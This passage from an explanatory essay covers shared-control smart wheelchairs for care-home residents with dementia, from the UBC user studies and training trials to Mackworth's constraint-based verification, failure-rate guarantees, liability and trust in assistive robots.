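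The team did not include an ordinary powered wheelchair for comparison, because they thought it too dangerous for people whom assessors had already turned down. The rankings therefore can't show whether the residents liked the help at all. The most experienced driver said that the system "made no difference" to his driving and that he would not use it. The other nine thought the chair helped them. Rushton and colleagues reported in 2014 on separate interviews held before and after the driving sessions, in which participants spoke of getting a "dose of safety".

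Viswanathan and colleagues defend their small sample by saying the study was meant to gather design ideas. They argue that ten different people are more useful for this than a large group whose majority view would suit few of them. This is a good defense of the interviews, since one resident's fear of the table is worth knowing about however many share it, but not of the odds ratios, which are supposed to hold for other residents too.

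The other problem was that residents had to remember all three modes to rank them. The researchers asked for the ranking while the resident was still in the chair after the last run. They checked it against comments recorded during the drives and interviews held after each mode. The most recent mode would still have been the easiest to remember, but because the order was random, this is more likely to have made preferences harder to detect than to have created one.

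### When the driver is wrong

One woman in the study said she wanted the chair to go where she wanted, "even if it was the wrong thing", as long as it hurt nobody, which is close to the 2007 rule.

There is a good case for taking her at her word. A wrong turn in a care home usually delays the driver by a few minutes, and people without dementia take wrong turns and change their minds without asking anyone. When the chair directed one man to turn round, he objected, "but I do not want to go back that way". The man with Parkinson's insisted that even an automatic chair must let him change his destination. A chair that always corrected the route would overrule these men as well as people who are lost, because it can't distinguish a change of mind from a memory lapse.

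But this woman was often confused and disoriented, and she admitted that "my judgment isn't always good". She also thought that the chair should take over for drivers who were wandering or had poor judgment, which would sometimes include her. Her two views are compatible if the "wrong thing" means the wrong corridor and the chair takes over only in danger. But some wrong destinations, such as a stairwell or an outside door in winter, are dangerous even without a collision. A care home would have to add these to the safety constraints, and each addition would reduce the high-level control that the rule gives her. It seems reasonable for the chair to block the few places where she could be seriously harmed and, elsewhere, to remind her once where she was going and then let her drive on.

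Someone has to decide what goes on that list, and the resident may not be legally able to. In the 2011 pilot, every resident needed written consent from a substitute decision maker, and the later study accepted consent from either the substitute or the resident. Letting a parent join a two-week study is a much smaller decision than letting a machine drive her every day. A relative who worries about accidents may also prefer the automatic mode more than the resident does. Viswanathan and colleagues propose an interface through which the driver, the therapist or both could enter preferences and set when the chair changes modes. The home would still need a rule for whose choice counts when they disagree. At a minimum, the driver should always be able to stop the chair, as residents could in the study.

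Too much help may also make people worse at driving. A woman who often fell asleep in the automatic mode feared that she would "forget how to drive" if she always used it, and another worried that her mind would wander. Steering correction carries a milder version of this risk, because drivers get little practice at avoiding obstacles if the chair always steers round them. The man with Parkinson's proposed that the chair follow the order "safety first, then train, then compensate". This is sensible for a driver who is still learning. With progressive dementia, the skill may fade anyway, and the chair would have to take over more as the driver declines.

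The team also suggested a compromise that it had not tested. The chair would choose the speed and direction but move only while the driver pushed the joystick. The driver would not need to steer precisely but would have to stay awake. Every resident said at some point that they preferred driving to riding, and testing this design would help show how much a person has to do to feel that they are driving.

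### Later work on shared control

Mitchell and Miller continued with a project at UBC. The university's *Shared Control Wheelchair for Cognitively Impaired Older Adults* lists two aims for the project: a control system that lets an ageing driver share control with an intelligent program, and training programs that use such a chair.

In the later training studies, a person again took the computer's place. The operator in the Wizard-of-Oz study had stood in for software that did not exist yet, while in training a clinician could share the driving and step in before the learner made a mistake. For *A Chance to Try* (2019), Smith, Rismani and colleagues interviewed 15 occupational therapists and physiotherapists about this shared control. The therapists described it as "a big enabler" for people who might otherwise never get a chance to learn. In a 2019 UBC thesis, *Powered wheelchair skills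 training for older adults with cognitive impairment*, Smith found that trainers mostly relied on trial and error and stayed close to the chair for safety. Trial and error is hard for learners who forget their mistakes, so Smith tried a method that keeps mistakes to a minimum.

Smith, Miller and colleagues reported the trial in 2023 in *Evaluation of the feasibility of an error-minimized approach*. They assigned 25 older adults with cognitive impairment to either this training, called Co-pilot, or a comparison method, for 6 or 12 sessions. Everyone learned the skills needed to drive with only minor errors, regardless of method or number of sessions. The technology had problems in 14.5% of sessions. Participants and trainers said that shared control made them feel safe, but nothing in the trial suggests that residents needed shared control to learn, since the comparison group learned to drive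 too. The results support the woman who feared losing her skill, because they suggest that many residents have a skill worth keeping or can acquire one.

Help can also hinder people who drive well. How and colleagues describe CARMEN, a chair in which the driver and the computer share control of the direction. All its test users finished a household course with shared control, while some could not finish with collision prevention alone. Shared control was also generally more efficient, except for users with high cognitive ability, who may have resisted it.

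REACT, the program that Loke and colleagues tested with LUCI, tries to avoid such fights by leaving the driver's command alone unless LUCI would slow the chair sharply. To choose a new direction, it compares 21 headings within 60° of the driver's own and picks the one with the best score:

score = 1.25 × speed limit − 50 × angle from the driver's heading

The speed limit runs from 0 to 100, depending on how clear the way is, and the angle is in radians. For example, a limit of 10 straight ahead scores about 13, a limit of 60 at 30° to the right scores about 49, and a limit of 100 at 60° to the right scores about 73. With these limits, the chair turns the full 60°. The weights make a clear path count for more than the driver's direction, and Loke and colleagues acknowledge that the redirection can be aggressive.

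Drivers could turn REACT off with a button. The 29-year-old man with impaired vision rated his performance and confidence highest with REACT running, but his answers suggested he would use it less in his own surroundings. Loke and colleagues think the unexpected turns may have disoriented him. In his last session he preferred a gentler setting, which turned the chair less.

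## What it would take to trust such a robot

However control is divided, a care home has to be confident that the chair will behave as the designers intended. Mackworth discussed this problem for robots in general in his 2007 presidential address to the AAAI. In the article based on that address, *Agents, Bodies, Constraints, Dynamics, and Evolution* (2009), he wrote that the robots being built at the time were neither trustworthy nor reliable.

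Mackworth used Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics as an example. A robot may not harm a person or let one come to harm. It must obey people unless that would break the first law, and protect itself unless that would break either of the others. Mackworth called the laws, and much of the later discussion of robot ethics, naive because they presuppose technical abilities that engineers do not have. A law against harming people is of little use unless engineers can predict what the robot will do, state the law as an exact requirement, and check that the robot will meet it. Asimov never put his laws in a formal language, and many of his plots depend on the difference between a literal and a sensible reading. A literal reading of the first law, for example, might prevent a wheelchair from moving at all.

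Mackworth went further and wrote that any well-founded ethical discussion presupposes such methods. That seems too strong, because a care home can decide whether a daughter may overrule her mother's choice of driving mode without proving anything about the chair. His argument works better for rules that the machine itself must follow.

### Guarantees "within epsilon"

Mackworth accepted that real robots will never come with a 100% guarantee and asked instead for "within-epsilon guarantees". He did not define the phrase in the article. In mathematics, epsilon (ε) usually stands for a small positive number. Since he contrasts it with 100%, he probably meant that the chance of failure should be no more than some small amount:

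P(the robot breaks the requirement) ≤ ε

For a wheelchair, ε would have to be very small if failure means hitting a person. In a home with 20 chairs that each make six trips a day, an ε of 0.001 per trip means the chairs could hit someone about every eight days. To keep this to one person a year, ε would have to be about 1 in 44,000.

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below ε, testers need about 3/ε trips without a failure, which is 3,000 trips in the first case and about 131,000 in the second. The Toronto chair's 100 successful stops in 2013 rule out only failure rates above about 3%. This is a good reason to want proofs as well as tests. *Human-Centred Artificial Intelligence*, a section of the 2023 textbook by Mackworth and David Poole, also argues that testing cannot cover every rare event, while a proof that a system always meets its requirements could make people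 trust it more.

### Constraint-based agents

Mackworth and Ying Zhang developed a way to write such proofs in the 1990s. The UBC laboratory's first soccer robots had a planner on top of a separate controller that reacted to events. Mackworth recalled that adding new behaviours made this design unstable and that it was hard to debug, "let alone proving anything about it". He wanted one language for both levels and chose constraints, because a thermostat holding a temperature and a planner scheduling a day can both be described as solving constraints.

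In a constraint-based agent, the controller works continually to satisfy constraints that change as the robot and its surroundings move. The framework has three parts:

- Constraint nets model the robot's body, its controller and its environment.
- Timed for-all automata state how the robot must behave, including time limits. A designer can also use temporal logic, which gives words like "always" and "eventually" an exact meaning.
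- Verification methods check the model against the requirements. Model checking searches the states that the model can reach for one that breaks a requirement. Liapunov methods, from control theory, show that some measure of the remaining error keeps shrinking.

Mackworth says that a robot solves a constraint if it reaches a state where the constraint holds and stays there, or gets ever closer to one. He also allows a robot that leaves such a state but always returns soon enough. This looser definition works well for soccer. Pinar Muyan-Özçelik used the method to build a robot that finds, chases and kicks a ball. It always kicked the ball again eventually, both in simulation and on the floor, and in certain circumstances the researchers could prove that it would. But a wheelchair needs a requirement that it must never break. The looser definition is too lenient, because a chair that bumps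 into a man with a cane and then backs away has also returned to a safe distance.

Muyan-Özçelik's robot had four constraints in order of priority: get the ball into the camera image, centre it, turn the base to face the same way as the camera, and reach the ball. Each constraint had a solver that worked out a command for the motors. Arbiters between the solvers and the motors passed on the command for a higher-priority constraint and blocked the ones below until that constraint was satisfied, then let the next solver's command through. If the ball rolled out of view during the chase, the robot went back to looking for it. Constraints that did not compete for the same motors needed no arbiter, and the robot could work on them at the same time.

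### An example with a wheelchair

A wheelchair might have three constraints, in this order: avoid contact, obey the joystick, follow the route. This is an illustration and not the team's design.

Suppose a resident is driving down a corridor when a man with a cane steps out in front of her. The contact solver commands a stop, and the arbiter blocks the joystick's forward command however hard she pushes. When the man has gone, the joystick works again. If she then turns left where the route goes right, the chair goes left, which matches the team's 2007 rule.

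The joystick takes priority over the route constraint while the driver pushes it, but the constraint causes trouble when she lets go. If letting go counts as a command to stop, the route solver never controls the motors. If it counts as no command, the chair could drive off by itself, which would probably alarm the residents who were anxious in the automatic mode. It would be better for the route solver to give spoken directions, as NOAH does, instead of controlling the motors. The driver could then hear the directions and still go where she likes.

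"Avoid contact" also needs an exact definition. Suppose it means that the chair must always stay at least 0.3 m from every object, but the resident has to get within 0.1 m of a table to eat. No controller can satisfy both constraints. If the safety constraint ranks first, engineers could prove that the chair meets it, but the resident still could not reach her lunch. The Wizard-of-Oz study needed an exception for parking for the same reason.

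A limit on speed instead of distance avoids the conflict. Suppose that the chair may cover at most half of the remaining distance x per second, which is the study's two-second rule without the stop at 0.3 m. If the resident drives straight at the table as fast as the rule allows, then

dx/dt = −x/2, so x(t) = x(0) × e^(−t/2)

The distance keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. Starting from 0.6 m, the chair gets within 5 cm of the table in about five seconds. This is a small Liapunov proof, with x as the measure that shrinks. It shows that the resident can reach the table and will not hit it.

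### What a proof leaves out

The proof above assumes that the table stands still. If the obstacle is a person walking towards the chair at 1 m/s from 0.6 m away, the two meet in about half a second. Stopping the chair immediately would only delay this to 0.6 seconds. So no controller can guarantee that a chair in a busy corridor never touches anyone. Engineers could try to prove that the chair meets a weaker requirement, for example that it is never moving towards a person when they touch. But a resident with a walker could still trip over a chair that meets this requirement.

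The proof also assumes that the chair has a value for x. The Toronto camera could not detect anything closer than about half a metre, so the chair would not have that value for most of its approach to the table.

Mackworth recognized this problem. He lists uncertainty about how the robot moves, noise in its measurements and disturbances from the environment, and he and Robert St-Aubin developed probabilistic constraint nets to deal with them. These nets let engineers verify that a requirement holds with some probability. Engineers still have to test how often the camera misses a cane, but it is much easier to test a camera on thousands of canes than to send residents on thousands of trips.

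The man with Parkinson's disease in the Wizard-of-Oz study pointed out that a chair might have to hit a box to avoid hitting a person. A single rule that treats all contact alike provides no basis for choosing the box. Designers could fix this by splitting the rule in two and ranking avoiding people above avoiding objects.

Strict ranking goes wrong in other cases, however. The chair would have to crash into a table to avoid even a tiny chance of brushing a visitor's sleeve, and the driver's legs might hit the table first. A sensible chair would consider how bad each outcome is and how likely:

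expected harm = the sum, over the possible outcomes, of probability × severity

NOAH's POMDP already does this kind of weighing when it decides whether to speak. The arbiters Mackworth described in 2009 use only the order of the constraints. Weighing harms also has a drawback, because somebody has to decide how many bruised shins are as bad as one broken hip. Formal methods can't settle that, but they require the designers to write down their answer.

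### Did the wheelchairs shape these views?

Mackworth and Zhang published the framework's main ideas between 1993 and 1995, more than ten years before the first wheelchair papers, so the framework can't have come from the wheelchair work. There is better evidence that the framework influenced the wheelchairs. In 2007 the wheelchair team cited Mackworth's papers with Zhang and St-Aubin in its plans to investigate constraint-based designs for the chair's controller and to use formal methods to verify that it was safe and reached its goals.

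Little seems to have come of the plan. The team's main later papers, on NOAH and the Wizard-of-Oz study, report neither a constraint-based controller nor a formal verification. NOAH had separate programs for stopping, planning and prompting, which is closer to the layered design that Mackworth had given up in his robot soccer work. In the Wizard-of-Oz study a person acted as the controller, so there was no program to verify. The team had the expertise, since Mitchell had worked on reachable sets, which can show whether a modelled chair could ever collide. Perhaps it was too early to prove things about a chair while the team was still finding out what residents wanted from it. A driver with dementia is also very hard to model.

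Mackworth wrote only briefly about wheelchairs in 2009. He presents the UBC prototype as an example of a helpful robot, mentions smart wheelchairs among technologies for older people, and blames liability for their absence from the market. His detailed example of a constraint-based agent is the soccer robot. His *Architectures and Ethics for Robots* (2011), a chapter in a book on machine ethics, again proposes constraint satisfaction as a "firmer technical foundation" for codes of robot ethics.

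The remark about liability is the most likely to have come from the wheelchair work, since the team had already listed liability as a major obstacle in 2007, but Mackworth does not say where he got it. *Retrospect and Prospect*, from the previous edition of his textbook with Poole, raises the question "Can we trust robots?" straight after a paragraph on smart wheelchairs and robot companions, which may be another sign of the wheelchair work's influence. This isn't strong evidence, because he had asked much the same question about self-driving cars in 2009. The wheelchairs probably gave him a concrete case for views he already held.

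### Getting a chair into a care home

Mackworth wrote in 2009 that it was "almost impossible" to get an insurance company to back a smart wheelchair, whether as a project or as a product. Insurers estimate risks from past accidents, and a new kind of chair has no accident record. Blame is also harder to assign when the computer can override the driver. The driver steers an ordinary powered wheelchair, but if an intelligent one hits someone, the fault could lie with the driver, the software, the sensor or the therapist who chose the settings. A guarantee within epsilon would help make up for the missing accident record by giving the insurer a number to work with.

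Clinicians were reluctant too. In 2016 the team called their lack of support a key barrier to longer trials with cognitively impaired older adults. Clinicians worried about safety and about what these drivers could manage. They and the funders would also want evidence that the chair was better than current practice, which is hard to get without longer trials.

The team suggested starting with large trials of people who already drive powered wheelchairs and whom assessors consider safe. This would raise fewer liability concerns and show how reliable the equipment is over months of real use, including how often a sensor fails or a chair stops for no reason. It would reveal much less about the benefits, since safe drivers have few collisions to prevent. Such a trial could persuade a care home that the chair works, but it would not show whether the chair makes an unsafe driver safe enough.

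Another proposal was to sell the intelligent parts separately. The chair in the Wizard-of-Oz study was specially modified, but the team later developed sensors and software that could be added to ordinary commercial wheelchairs. The team hoped this would reduce the cost and perhaps some of the regulatory barriers for medical devices. Users could also choose only the features they needed, such as help with docking under a table. But wheelchairs differ in weight, braking and turning, so a proof or test on one model may not hold for another.

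Some products, such as LUCI, have reached the market, so liability no longer keeps all such technology off it. LUCI did so without public evidence of a failure rate close to one in 44,000. A care home that bans powered wheelchairs because of dementia would also learn little from the hospital test of LUCI, since the drivers were younger than most care-home residents.

### Mackworth's later views

Mackworth was not much more optimistic by 2023. In *Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, a set of lecture slides for their textbook, Poole and Mackworth (2023) ask whether we can trust AI systems and answer "Not now." They add that people see a system as trustworthy only when confident that it will reliably do the right thing. So people might not trust even a perfectly safe chair if they had no good grounds for confidence in it.

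*Human-Centred Artificial Intelligence* names smart wheelchairs as a beneficial technology and cites the team's work. It suggests that people can come to trust a partly autonomous system by using it, if it proves reliable, but warns that this trust may be misplaced in rare situations. The man with Parkinson's who tested the chair by steering at passing staff was building trust this way. A few successful tests convinced him, though they could not have revealed a fault that appears once in a thousand trips.

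Poole and Mackworth's view of human control is close to the wheelchair team's 2007 rule. They note that drivers can tell a car where to go but can't usefully adjust its anti-lock brakes in real time. They also warn that people can take over in an emergency only if they're paying attention, and that drivers of highly automated vehicles may be distracted or asleep. One resident often fell asleep while the wheelchair was in automatic mode, so a care home shouldn't count on the driver to catch the chair's mistakes.

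They are also cautious about explanations, citing research by Bansal and colleagues, who found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendation whether or not it was correct. This could matter for a chair that gives reasons for its directions, because the residents who are least sure of the way already rely on its directions most.

*Retrospect and Prospect* proposes that a system could learn a person's values by observing behaviour, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. This would need care with these drivers. If a resident with dementia often wanders to the same locked door, the chair might infer that she wants to go there. Asking her would be better where possible, in keeping with the disability rights slogan "Nothing about us without us," which the 2023 edition quotes.

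Poole and Mackworth write in their discussion of liability that AI already has serious problems with insurance, and that codes of ethics are necessary but not sufficient. They list product certification and independent oversight among the other ways to make AI safe, and warn that companies often gain influence over their regulators. Certification would suit care homes, since few of them could check a proof or run 131,000 test trips. The chapter's opening, *The Social Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, adds that people expect to be able to appeal decisions and hold someone accountable. For a resident whose chair will not go through a door, this would mean having someone nearby who can find out why and let her through.

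Mackworth has continued to speak about AI policy. *Can Canada constrain AI?*, a May 2026 notice from UBC Computer Science, introduces an interview with him about the difficulty of regulating AI, age-based bans, and how companies train chatbots to flag harmful actors. The notice does not list assistive robots as a topic.
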